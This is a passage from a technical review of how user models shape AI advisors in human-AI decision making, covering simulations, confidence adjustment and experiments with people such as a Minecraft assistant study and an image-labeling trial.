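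Feedback can also run through the training data. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a company that trains a model on its experts' past decisions, shows the experts the model's predictions, and then trains the next version on the decisions they make with its help. A hospital that uses doctors' diagnoses as training labels works this way, because finding the true diagnosis in every case would cost too much.

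Sühr and colleagues describe the process with a function that maps the model's quality to the quality of the decisions people make using it. If people never do worse than the model, each version is at least as good as the last, and quality settles at a stable point. If they never do better than the model, quality falls until it settles at a lower stable point. A continuous function has at least one stable point and may have several, and the starting model determines which one the company reaches. The company cannot tell a good stable point from a bad one by its own measure, because the model agrees perfectly with the experts at both.

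To see what such a function looks like, Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 participants each solve 10 knapsack problems, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The correct answers are known, so they could score both the participants' solutions and the model's suggestions. Participants improved on the suggestions at many levels of model quality, but sometimes submitted a solution worse than the suggestion, although comparing the two was fairly easy. Paying them for performance did not help. Sühr and colleagues estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. They extrapolated this from people's responses to models of different quality and did not retrain a model on the participants' answers.

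A developer could try to predict how users will adapt and train for that. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet considered making adherence depend on the advice but decided against it, partly because they expect the problem to become intractable for long sequences of decisions. They also point out that any rule for how adherence changes rests on a theory of why people ignore advice, and that theory could be wrong too. They suggest estimating adherence during use instead, but when the advice matches what a person would have done anyway, no one can tell from the data whether the person followed it.

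## Simulations that train for one kind of user and test on another

Simulation can measure how much a wrong user model reduces team performance on a particular task, because the developer writes the simulated user and knows exactly how it behaves. The most informative arrangement is a crossed design, in which the developer defines several kinds of user, trains one advisor for each, and tests every advisor with every kind of user. The results form a table with a row for each assumed user and a column for each actual one.

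The forecasting example from the previous section can be worked out by hand. If an advisor is built for people who move a fraction w₀ of the way toward its advice, a person who actually moves a fraction w ends up with (1 − w/w₀)² times the squared error they would have had without advice.

| Advisor built for | Real w = 0.25 | Real w = 0.5 | Real w = 0.75 | Real w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ = 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
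| w₀ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| w₀ = 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| w₀ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

The error is zero on the diagonal, where the assumed and real users match. Zero is the lowest possible error for every user here, so each of the other entries is a regret. The bottom row is the accuracy-trained baseline, an advisor that recommends its own best estimate.

Underestimating how closely users follow advice is worse than overestimating it. An advisor built for people who barely listen leaves people who follow advice completely with nine times the error they would have had alone. The opposite mistake leaves users with 0.56 times the error they would have had alone, which is still an improvement. If all four kinds of user are equally common, the average errors by row are 3.5, 0.375, 0.167 and 0.219, so only the advisor built for w₀ = 0.75 improves on the baseline.

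### Weighting cases by the chance that users take the advice

Mahmood and colleagues simulated classification tasks with every pairing of training user and test user. Each simulated user has a confidence C in their own judgment of each case. They keep that judgment if C is above a personal threshold τ and adopt the AI's recommendation otherwise. The AI's stated confidence does not affect this decision, unlike in the model of Bansal and colleagues.

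If the threshold varies between users or from one case to the next, let F(C) be the probability that it lies below C. The expected loss on a case is then

F(C) × (loss of the person's judgment) + (1 − F(C)) × (loss of the AI's recommendation).

The AI's training cannot change the first term, so the developer can drop it. The second term is the ordinary training loss multiplied by

w = 1 − F(C),

which is the probability that the user adopts the advice on that case. With a single known threshold, the weight is 1 for cases below it and 0 for cases above it. With thresholds spread evenly over the range, the weight falls in a straight line as confidence rises. Mahmood and colleagues use that version, w = 1 − C, as a default when they do not know the distribution.

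Because F(C) never decreases as C increases, every threshold distribution gives a case at least as much weight as any case on which the user is more confident. The distributions differ only in how strongly they favor low-confidence cases. The weights would not matter if the AI could be accurate on every case, since it would not have to trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others.

#### Five kinds of user

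The simulated task was college admission, with 100,000 synthetic applicants described by a grade average and a test score. Three quarters belonged to a privileged group, for whom the test score better predicted the right decision, while grades were the better predictor for the underprivileged group. The simulated decision makers were right on 90% of privileged applicants and 60% of underprivileged ones, and their confidence stayed within 0.1 of those rates.

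Mahmood and colleagues gave these decision makers five distributions of thresholds between 0.5 and 1: spread evenly (uniform), leaning toward the low end (unbalanced), clustered at both extremes (U-shaped), clustered in the middle (inverted U), or always equal to 0.75. For each distribution, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, with the matching weights. They trained a sixth with equal weights as the accuracy-trained baseline. Then they paired all six with all five kinds of user and repeated the procedure five times.

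Weights matched to the users' threshold distribution improved most on the baseline for every kind of user. Weights built for the wrong distribution still improved on it notably in most cases, and the default w = 1 − C did reasonably well in many. However, the wrong weights often did not help users with U-shaped thresholds.

The simulation's settings suggest why. The next table shows the weight each distribution puts on the two groups, assuming confidence is spread evenly within 0.1 of the accuracy rates. The last column combines these weights with the group sizes.

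| Thresholds | Average weight, privileged | Average weight, underprivileged | Share of adopted advice that concerns privileged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| U-shaped | 0.28 | 0.72 | 54% |
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.80 | 43% |
| Inverted U | 0.13 | 0.87 | 31% |
| Unbalanced | 0.05 | 0.65 | 20% |
| Always 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Equal weighting, the baseline, is at one end of the range, and most of the real distributions are far from it. Users with inverted-U thresholds should get 31%, and every other weighting comes closer to that than the baseline's 75%. Users with U-shaped thresholds should get 54%. Only the uniform weights are clearly closer to that target than the baseline, which misses it by 21 percentage points. The inverted-U weights miss it by 23 points, the unbalanced weights by 34 and the fixed-threshold weights by 54.

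Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all users accept every recommendation and the other half accept none. A randomly chosen user then has a one-half chance of adopting the advice on every case, however confident they are. Training should therefore weight all cases equally, so training for accuracy is the best way to train for team performance.

Mahmood and colleagues also varied the average threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 while keeping the default weights, and usually found substantial gains over the baseline. The gain depended less on the threshold than on whether the person and the accuracy-trained AI were good at the same cases, and it was largest when they were. When they were good at different cases, the accuracy-trained AI already did well where the person was weak, and weighting produced nearly the same model.

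#### Users who misjudge their own skill

In another set of runs, the simulated users were often underconfident about privileged applicants and overconfident about underprivileged ones. Two parameters, ranging from 1 (always) down to 0.1, set how often the user's confidence was centered on their true accuracy in each group. Thresholds lay between 0.8 and 0.9. Mahmood and colleagues compared the baseline with two weighted advisors, one using confidence (w = 1 − C) and the other using the person's true accuracy (w = 1 − accuracy). Accuracy would be a sensible substitute for confidence if people knew how accurate they were.

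The confidence-weighted advisor beat the baseline at every setting. It also beat the accuracy-weighted advisor, especially when confidence was badly miscalibrated. Well-calibrated users adopt advice on at most half of the privileged applicants and on all of the underprivileged ones. At the worst setting, users adopt it on more than 80% of the privileged applicants and only about two thirds of the underprivileged ones, even though they need it more for the underprivileged. The accuracy weights still put four times as much weight on the underprivileged group, as if users asked for help where they needed it.

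These runs are reassuring about miscalibrated people, but less so about developers whose model of users is wrong. The accuracy-weighted advisor had the wrong user model, and it performed worse than the confidence-weighted advisor, which had access to each user's actual confidence on each training case. In practice, a developer has to estimate that confidence. For their experiment with people, which the next section covers, Mahmood and colleagues used the agreement between different people labeling the same image as a stand-in.

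### Estimating when an expert accepts advice

The weighting rule needs a probability of acceptance for each case, and it does not have to come from a threshold. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, estimate it from a record of each expert's past responses to advice. The expert judges each case first, and considering advice that contradicts this judgment costs some effort α. The advisor can also stay silent. Their algorithm, TeamRules, builds the advisor from if-then rules and picks the rules that minimize

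(probability of acceptance) × (error of the decision) + α × (contradiction),

summed over the training cases. It makes a recommendation only where a rule applies and the estimated probability of acceptance is above one half.

They compared it with two other ways of choosing rules. One optimizes the rules for accuracy and always gives advice. The other, which they adapted from an earlier method called HyRS, uses the expert's past decisions and can withhold advice, but does not account for how the expert responds to advice.

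The simulated experts were right on every case in one region of the data and close to guessing in another. "Rational" experts accepted advice exactly where they were weak, "irrational" experts accepted it exactly where they were strong, and "neutral" experts fell in between. The table shows the share of wrong final decisions when there is no penalty for considering advice, for data on loan applications (FICO) and on people's incomes (Adult).

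| Data and expert | Expert alone | TeamRules | HyRS | Accuracy-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, rational | 0.229 | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| FICO, neutral | 0.229 | 0.211 | 0.215 | 0.241 |
| FICO, irrational | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.412 |
| Adult, rational | 0.171 | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
| Adult, neutral | 0.171 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
| Adult, irrational | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.234 |

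TeamRules was given a perfect model of when each expert would accept advice, but the accuracy-trained advisor still beat it on both datasets when the experts were rational. Rational experts discard bad advice, so the best policy is to advise on every case, and TeamRules did slightly worse because it tried to learn from limited data when to withhold advice. The accuracy-trained advisor did poorly with the other experts. On FICO, it nearly doubled the error rate of irrational experts, while TeamRules could not help them and gave no advice.

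Wolczynski and colleagues consider neutral experts the most realistic, but TeamRules helped them only a little. It prevented about 2 errors per 100 decisions on FICO and almost none on Adult. Its main value for these experts was that it didn't make their decisions worse. A version that had to advise on every case lost this protection and made more errors with neutral and irrational experts on FICO.

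#### Random errors and systematic errors

Wolczynski and colleagues then replaced the perfect knowledge with an estimate from a standard classifier trained to predict acceptance. They made the classifier progressively less accurate by training it on fewer observations of the expert's behavior. With an effort cost of 0.3 on the FICO data, TeamRules generally still beat HyRS when the acceptance model was right on 60% to 85% of cases, depending on the setting. The more TeamRules gained with a perfect acceptance model, the less accurate the model could become before the gain disappeared.

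An acceptance model that is right only 60% of the time can still help if its errors are random. The cases where the expert accepts advice get an average weight of 0.6, and the others get 0.4, so training still favors the right cases, but less strongly. At 50% accuracy, all cases have the same average weight, and training becomes ordinary accuracy training. Random errors therefore move a team-trained advisor back toward the baseline. Wolczynski and colleagues describe the same effect, with the advisor's focus spreading randomly over the whole dataset as the acceptance model gets worse.

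Systematic errors can do much more harm than scattered ones at the same accuracy. Suppose a doctor accepts advice on half of all patients, and 80% of those patients are older. An acceptance model that wrongly predicts rejection for all of these older patients, and is otherwise correct, is also right 60% of the time. But it gives zero weight to 80% of the cases where the advice will affect the decision. Shrinking the training set, as in this test, tends to produce scattered errors. Data that leave out a whole group of patients, or the night shift, would produce concentrated errors.

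#### When acceptance depends on how confident the advice is

In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski and colleagues extended the method to experts whose acceptance depends on both their own confidence and the advisor's stated confidence. Training can therefore change how often the expert accepts by choosing rules that justify higher confidence. The stated confidence is the share of training cases on which the rule was right, so training cannot simply raise it, as it can with the loss Bansal and colleagues used.

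The simulated experts follow a quantal response formula that earlier researchers developed from people's responses to AI advice. The simulated developer, who never sees this formula, records how an expert responds to a simple first advisor, trains a classifier on those responses, and uses its predictions to train the real advisor.

One comparison method is identical to TeamRules except that, by design, it wrongly assumes the expert accepts all advice. Wolczynski and colleagues tested it on a simulated heart specialist, modeled on evidence that physicians misdiagnose heart failure more often in women. The specialist was right on 90% of male patients and 60% of female patients but was 97.5% confident about both. They counted having to consider ten contradictions as equal to one wrong diagnosis.

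Here a good advisor has to be both accurate and convincing. TeamRules gave 65% of its advice on female patients, although most patients were men. The specialist accepted its advice on women nearly twice as often as that of the accuracy-trained advisor, and the accuracy-trained advisor made the specialist's results worse overall. The version that assumed full acceptance also gave highly accurate advice on women, but its rules were not confident enough to persuade the specialist. It therefore corrected fewer mistakes and used up effort on advice that the specialist rejected.

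A second example shows how much can depend on the penalties the developer assumes for each kind of error. The simulated expert missed the disease in 40% of the younger patients who had it, and the penalty for each missed case was three times that for a false alarm. TeamRules added 0.218 per patient by catching cases the expert had missed and lost 0.094 through new false alarms. With TeamRules, the expert made 17.6% more errors, though mostly false alarms.

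The gain from caught cases is proportional to the penalty for missing one. With the same advice and the same responses, the expert would do better with the advisor than alone only if a missed case were at least 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two errors were equally bad, the expert would have done better alone. The accuracy-trained advisor, which was trained with the same penalties, improved on the expert alone only at a ratio of at least 2.9.

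#### Withdrawing an advisor that makes things worse

Wolczynski and colleagues also tested one trained advisor on experts who respond differently from the one it was built for. They measured the mismatch with the AUC of the acceptance model, which is the probability that the model scores a recommendation the expert accepts higher than one the expert rejects. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was above 0.9 for the original expert. The researchers then added increasing random noise to the experts' responses without retraining the advisor.

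On the heart disease data, the advisor became steadily less valuable as the mismatch grew. In some settings it became harmful, mainly where considering advice was burdensome and the advisor had little room to improve on the expert.

Their safeguard is a trial before deployment, in which the expert works with the advisor on validation cases where mistakes have no consequences. If the team does worse than the expert alone, the expert never receives that advisor. This check needs no user model because it measures the team's results directly. With the check in place, the mismatched advisors no longer reduced the expert's value.

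In most settings, however, the results were identical with and without the check, because TeamRules already stays silent when it predicts its advice won't help. Wolczynski and colleagues describe the improvement as slight, and it came from a setting where the mistakes were random. TeamRules can hold back bad advice only if its acceptance model detects the risk.

A trial with a single expert is also noisy. The heart disease data had 87 validation patients. Suppose the advice changes whether the decision is right for 10% of patients and adds a net 3 errors per 100. The standard error of the measured difference is then about 3.4 errors per 100, so the harmful advisor would pass the trial roughly one time in five. A trial of this size can reliably detect an advisor that does serious damage, but detecting small losses would take several hundred cases per expert.

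### Advice that also teaches

Advice can also shape what a person learns. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) studies an AI that recommends which diagnostic tests to run. For each patient, the doctor sees the results of the recommended tests, infers the missing results from them, and predicts the outcome as a weighted sum. The doctor starts with the wrong weight for each test, and the error in that weight shrinks each time the doctor sees the test's result directly.

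Earlier research proved that a fixed policy, which always recommends the same tests, is optimal when test results are independent. Guan and colleagues prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly when results are correlated. Their proof uses a test whose importance the doctor badly misjudges. Recommending it once early on would permanently correct the misjudgment, but a fixed policy either never recommends it or keeps recommending it in place of more useful tests. The ratio of the fixed policy's loss to the best possible loss grows at least in proportion to δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. That quantity is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. The best policy starts with a varied selection of tests and later settles on a fixed set.

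Their smallest example has two equally important tests, of which the doctor can run one per patient. The doctor initially gives both a weight of zero. For this case they derive an exact rule, which is to alternate between the tests if their correlation ρ exceeds

√((1 − δ)/(1 − δ/α²)),

and otherwise always to run the same one. Here α is the factor by which each look divides the error in a weight. If each look halves the error and δ = 0.99, the threshold is only 0.115.

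In this example, assuming the wrong structure does more harm than assuming the wrong number. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5. A developer who believes it is 0.25 still recommends alternating and loses nothing. So does a developer who thinks that each look removes only a third of the error, since the threshold then rises only to 0.134. A developer who assumes that the tests are independent recommends the same test every time. The doctor never learns what the other test means, and the total discounted loss is 103.3 instead of 80.0, or 29% higher. At a correlation of 0.9, it is four times as high.

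Guan and colleagues ran simulations with wrong values for the doctor's initial weights, the correlations, the way the doctor fills in missing results, and the speed of learning. Errors of up to 50% reduced performance by less than 20%. This is useful to a developer who trusts the model's structure but is unsure of its settings. In all of these runs, though, the doctor still runs the tests that the AI recommends, learns about a test only by seeing its result, and does not forget. A doctor who ignores an unfamiliar recommendation never gets the early look at the test's result that the policy depends on, and changing the learning speed does not represent that behavior.

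### Assistants that infer what the user wants

An assistant that works alongside a person for hundreds of steps also needs a user model to work out the person's goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, study this as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI act in the same environment and share the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is for. The person builds a house in the game Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

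For a given model of the person, the developer can search for the assistant that cooperates with it best. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with a model trained to imitate human players. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, plans ahead using one neural network that predicts both the person's next actions and the rewards. They compared it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on 1,000 games with houses that did not appear in training.

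| Assistant | Share of house completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO learns to do almost nothing because the assistant doesn't know the plan early in training, so most of its blocks are wrong and lose points. This failure has little to do with the user model. The same imitation model played the person in training and testing, so the figures in this comparison show how well each algorithm exploits a correct user model.

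Laidlaw and colleagues treat the choice of human model as a separate problem. They note that earlier research on assistance games used simulated people who plan or learn by reinforcement, and that these can behave very differently from real people. They found that the most effective human models for training combined imitation of real players with planning. They also tested the assistant with human players.

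A calculation shows how a wrong model of the user misleads such an assistant. Suppose the assistant has to infer whether the user wants a one-story or a two-story house, with both equally likely at first. It assumes a simple form of quantal response, in which the user takes an action that fits their goal 80% of the time and one that fits the other goal 20% of the time.

If the user behaves this way, a wrong rationality parameter does limited damage. After ten actions, of which eight fit the true goal, an assistant that assumes 60% instead of 80% favors the right house by 11 to 1. One that assumes 95% favors it by millions to one. The overestimate is more dangerous early on. The first action has a 20% chance of being a slip, and the assistant that assumes 95% would then favor the wrong house by 19 to 1 and might start building it.

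Suppose users prefer to start on the ground floor whichever house they want. Those who want one story work there 90% of the time, and those who want two stories do so 70% of the time. A user who wants two stories will typically take seven of the first ten actions on the ground floor. The assistant with the 80% model counts seven actions as evidence for one story and three for two, which gives odds of 256 to 1 for the wrong house. Lowering the parameter to 60% still gives odds of about 5 to 1 for the wrong house. Every value above 50% favors the wrong house, and more observations make the assistant more certain of it. A model that included the habit would favor the right house by 4.6 to 1 from the same ten actions.

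Hong and colleagues simulated modest biases, but the habit in this example is strong enough that the user's typical behavior resembles that of someone with the other goal. A parameter for how rational people are makes the inference more or less cautious, but it cannot represent people's habit of starting with the ground floor.

### Errors that simulated users cannot reveal

A crossed table includes only the users its designers thought of, and these usually share assumptions with the advisor's training. Mahmood and colleagues varied the thresholds in five ways, but none of their simulated users paid attention to the AI's stated confidence, and all became more willing to take advice as their own confidence fell. Their finding that wrong weights usually help depends on that shared tendency. It doesn't show that wrong weights would help users who accept advice when they are in a hurry, or who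 accept it most readily when it confirms what they already believe.

Simulated users also tend not to react to the advisor they get. In the heart specialist example, up to ten contradictions per corrected diagnosis counted as worthwhile, and the simulated specialist kept considering each one on its merits. Wolczynski and colleagues cite field research in which experts who faced too many contradictions began to ignore the AI. The formula for acceptance includes the two confidence levels but not past advice, so no amount of bad advice could make this specialist stop listening. Similarly, the simulated player in the Minecraft game responds to the current state of the house and the plan, but not to what the assistant has done before. A real player might stop building and watch after the assistant has torn down a wall twice.

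Simulation can also hide the previous section's problem of fitting a user model to one advisor and using it to train another. In *The Value of AI Advice*, the same formula generates the expert's responses to both advisors, so the expert's underlying behavior cannot change from one advisor to the other.

A crossed table gives the regret for each combination of advisor and user but not the share of users in each column. In the forecasting example, suppose some people move halfway toward the advice and the rest adopt it completely. The advisor built for people who move halfway beats the accuracy-trained one only if those people make up more than 80% of users. Developers can learn the actual share only by observing people.

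## Experiments with real people

Experiments with people can show whether an advisor built on a simple user model still helps users who don't behave as the model assumes. Researchers have tested a classifier trained for team performance, advice with adjusted confidence, a building assistant, and a system that chooses what kind of help to show. The adapted version beat a conventional one each time, but in at least two experiments the gain may have had little to do with the user model's accuracy.

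### A less accurate advisor that helped more

Mahmood and colleagues tested their weighting rule, which gives training cases more weight when people are less confident about them, on photographs from ten categories. Five categories were everyday objects, such as garbage trucks and golf balls, and five were dogs, mostly breeds that are hard to tell apart. To estimate people's confidence, they first had 206 online workers label images without help, about nine workers per image. They used the share of workers who gave the most common answer as the confidence for that image, and trained a network to predict this share for the rest of the training images.

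The researchers stopped training both advisors at 65% accuracy, close to what people achieved alone, because a fully trained classifier would have left people little to add. They then randomly assigned one of the two advisors to each of 130 other workers, who labeled 18 images each. The table shows the percentage of correct labels. The figures for people alone come from the earlier group, who labeled different images, so they are only a rough reference.

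| Images | People alone | Accuracy-trained advisor alone | Team-trained advisor alone | People with accuracy-trained advisor | People with team-trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86 | 86 | 63 | 82 | 86 |
| Dogs | 46 | 61 | 71 | 55 | 64 |
| Higher predicted confidence | 72 | 85 | 64 | 81 | 85 |
| Lower predicted confidence | 47 | 61 | 70 | 57 | 65 |
| All | 66 | 73 | 67 | 68 | 75 |

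About 70% of the overall gain came from the dogs. The 4-point gain on objects is less certain. Mahmood and colleagues call it highly significant in their table but insignificant in their text. With about 570 answers per group, the standard error of the difference is roughly 2 points, which supports the text.

The team-trained advisor was wrong on 37% of the objects, but people who used it labeled 86% of those objects correctly. They evidently rejected most of the bad advice, as the user model assumes. Their overall accuracy was 75%, compared with 73% for the accuracy-trained advisor alone, but that difference is small enough to be chance. People who worked with the accuracy-trained advisor would have been more accurate if they had always followed its advice.

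The real users differed from the assumed ones in several ways:

- The advisor assumed one confidence level per image for everybody, although someone who owns a border terrier will be more confident about that breed than most people. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of confidence, since people can agree on a wrong answer.
- The weights assumed that the thresholds for taking advice were spread evenly, but the experimenters did not measure anyone's threshold.
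- The model's users adopt the advice whenever their confidence is low. The workers did not always do so on the dogs, where they reached 64% with an advisor that was right on 71%.
- The model's users take no account of the advisor's quality. If acceptance on the dogs were random, the accuracy figures would imply that people accepted about 60% of the accuracy-trained advisor's suggestions and 72% of the team-trained advisor's. The model implies equal shares, but these estimates are too noisy to contradict it.

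Mahmood and colleagues report people's final answers but not their first judgments, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered. Still, a rough estimate of where people need help was enough to improve the result.

### Advice with adjusted confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the recommendations the same and changed only the confidence shown to participants. Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions in one of four tasks: placing a painting in an art period, recognizing an American city from a photograph, detecting sarcasm in online comments, or guessing a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice as a mark on the same slider, and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants.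 It was right about 80% of the time, and its original confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

The user model has two parts, fitted to nearly 8,000 answers from 246 people. The first predicts whether a person changes their answer after seeing the advice, and the second predicts how far the answer moves if it changes. Both are small neural networks that take in the person's initial answer, the advice, and personal details such as age, education and opinion of AI. People changed their answers between 35% and 56% of the time, depending on the task.

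They then searched for the confidence display that would give the best final answers according to this model. If A is the log-odds of the advisor's confidence, the display shows the log-odds

sign(A) · (α|A| + β), with α and β at least zero.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. A larger β raises the minimum, so with β = 1 users never see a confidence below 73%. The adjustment is the same for everyone and never changes the recommended answer. The best settings included a large β, which made even low-confidence advice look fairly confident.

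Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new American participants per task and randomly showed them advice with either the original or the adjusted confidence. The adjusted advice made participants more accurate, and more confident in the right answer, on nearly all tasks. The gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was right about 90% and 87% of the time, than for the other two tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. They then tested the same adjustment on British participants, 50 each for paintings and cities. It raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The combined gain in accuracy over both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the gain for cities alone could be due to chance.

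The British result shows that the adjustment carries over to people who were not in the fitting data, but it is weaker evidence on whether the fitted model was necessary. In another experiment, with 100 people on the painting task, Vodrahalli and colleagues compared the fitted adjustment with two crude displays that showed the same confidence for every recommendation. The last column compares people with similar first answers because the groups started at different levels.

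| Confidence shown | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain, adjusted for first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Fitted adjustment | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always moderate | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always very high | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

Vodrahalli and colleagues prefer the fitted version because it led more people to change their answers. But it was no better for accuracy than always showing very high confidence, which requires no user model. The advice on this task was much better than the participants' own judgment, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped.

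#### When overstated confidence does harm

Overstating an advisor's confidence corrects for people who give advice too little weight, but it misleads people who already use advice well. Suppose the advisor is 70% sure of answer B on two questions, while the user is 65% sure of answer A on the first and 80% sure of A on the second. If these confidences are calibrated and the two judgments are independent, multiplying the odds favors B on the first question (56%) and A on the second (63%). The table compares a user who gives the advice full weight with one who gives it half weight on the log-odds scale. Doubling the advisor's log-odds raises its displayed confidence from 70% to 84%.

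| User | Confidence shown | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half weight | 70% | Chooses A, right 44% of the time | Chooses A, right 63% |
| Half weight | 84% | Chooses B, right 56% | Chooses A, right 63% |
| Full weight | 70% | Chooses B, right 56% | Chooses A, right 63% |
| Full weight | 84% | Chooses B, right 56% | Chooses B, right 37% |

The adjustment gains 11 points for the half-weight user on the first question and loses 26 points for the full-weight user on the second. If both questions are equally common, it helps on average only when fewer than about 30% of users give the advice full weight. The users it hurts were using the advice correctly before the adjustment. People who give advice too much weight would need a lower displayed confidence instead.

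The fitted user model predicts that people are most likely to change their answer when the advice is confident and wrong, because most of them start with the right answer and confident disagreement leads them to abandon it. Inflated confidence therefore has its strongest effect when the advice is wrong, and the average gain depends on the advice being right much more often than the user. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that the displayed confidence was too high.

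Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and consider it not yet suitable for practical use. They write that deployment would require an accurate model of human behavior. A developer who knew exactly how a person uses advice could fully correct that person's biases, sometimes by lowering the confidence the AI reports. Since nobody can model an individual perfectly, they suggest that future research find a way to account for errors in the model during optimization.

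### A building assistant modeled on five players

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their Minecraft assistant with 16 people. They had based its user model on 18 recorded building sessions by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. Each of the 16 participants built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it once alone and once each with the AssistanceZero assistant, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and an expert human helper. The order of these four builds varied between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and participants did not know which helper they had.

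On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone (one-sided test, 5% level). Several were impressed that it learned from corrections, for example by removing a whole set of wrong blocks after the player had broken one or two of them. A user model drawn from five people was therefore good enough to produce useful help for the 16 participants. But the two AI assistants differed in both their training method and how they used the user model, so comparing them does not isolate the model's value.

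Laidlaw and colleagues examined that question in simulation, using a crossed test with eight models of the human player. Real players had finished 25% of the house after three minutes and 80% after ten. A simulated player trained only to earn reward, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, had finished 79% after three minutes. One trained only to imitate people had finished 9% after three minutes and 41% after ten. The model that combined imitation and planning came closest to real players, with 26% and 75%.

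Assistants trained with the two purely reward-driven players performed worst in the crossed test. The human participants worked only with an assistant trained on a combined model, so the experiment did not measure how much real players would lose with one built for near-rational players.

### Choosing the kind of help for each person

People differ in how much they enjoy thinking hard about problems, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used this trait to adapt an advisor to its users. Participants chose the better of two exercise programs for fictional people with different goals and health conditions. For each decision, the system could show a recommendation with an explanation, only the explanation, a button to request both, or nothing.

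The researchers had 142 people make 24 decisions each with randomly varied help. They then used Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, to estimate which kind of help worked best in each situation, without specifying a formula for how people respond. A situation combined the person's need for cognition (high or low), two measures of their knowledge, the topic of the question, and whether the AI was right. This gave 64 situations and four kinds of help, so there were only about 13 decisions on average for each pairing of situation and help.

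Two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the resulting policies. People helped by the policy optimized for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than those given any alternative, including always showing a recommendation and explanation, always showing only an explanation, choosing the help at random, and a policy optimized for learning. Harvard's engineering school reports that in many cases the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The learning policy taught people more than the accuracy policy did only in the first experiment, and only among those with low need for cognition.

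These results are hard to attribute to the user model because the system knew on each question whether the AI's recommendation was right. Buçinca and colleagues used the AI's actual correctness as the input and acknowledge that this is unrealistic, although Harvard SEAS describes the input as the AI's confidence. Hiding wrong recommendations helps almost any user. In the two test experiments, the AI was wrong on 28.6% of questions. Someone who accepts every recommendation and would be right 60% of the time alone would improve from 71% to 89% if the system hid only the wrong ones, without adapting to the individual.

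The experiments also did not test mismatched policies, because participants received either a policy for their own level of need for cognition or one of the baselines. Among the first 142 people, those with high need for cognition requested optional advice more than twice as often as those with low need for cognition, who rarely did. This suggests that a mismatch could hurt, since a policy that relies on the request button would leave many people with low need for cognition without help.

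Buçinca and colleagues also cite two earlier systems, by Noti and Chen and by Ma and colleagues, that used a model of the decision maker to show advice only when it was likely to help. Both groups reported that the person and the AI did better together than either did alone.

### The comparison that is missing

These experiments compare an adapted advisor with a conventional one, so they measure the gain from adaptation but not the regret from errors in the user model. The 7-point gain in the image experiment could have occurred whether the team-trained advisor was the best possible one for those workers or a better user model would have added another 10 points. The same gain could also have come from a model that was wrong in most details but right that people need more help with dogs than with garbage trucks.

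An advisor can also harm some users even when the average gain is positive. If three quarters of users gained 11 points and the rest lost 5, the average gain would still be 7. The image experiment could not detect this because each person labeled only 18 images with a single advisor, and an accuracy measured on 18 images has a standard error of about 10 points.

To measure how much a wrong user model reduces team performance, researchers would have to give some people an advisor built for a different kind of user. For the image task, they could recruit dog breeders and people who cannot tell the breeds apart, train one advisor for each group, and test each group with both advisors and with one trained for accuracy. With 65 people in each of the six combinations, or 390 people, the experiment would usually detect an average advantage of about 4 points for the matching advisor, provided that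 answers from the same person are not strongly correlated. None of the experiments above included such a condition. The British test of adjusted confidence came closest, but it had no adjustment fitted to British users for comparison.

### Evidence from actual use

No published field trial appears to compare a team-trained advisor with an accuracy-trained one in routine work. The field evidence described earlier, on merchants who overrode a data-driven tool, shows that adherence can be low. It does not show how a tool designed to account for low adherence would have performed.

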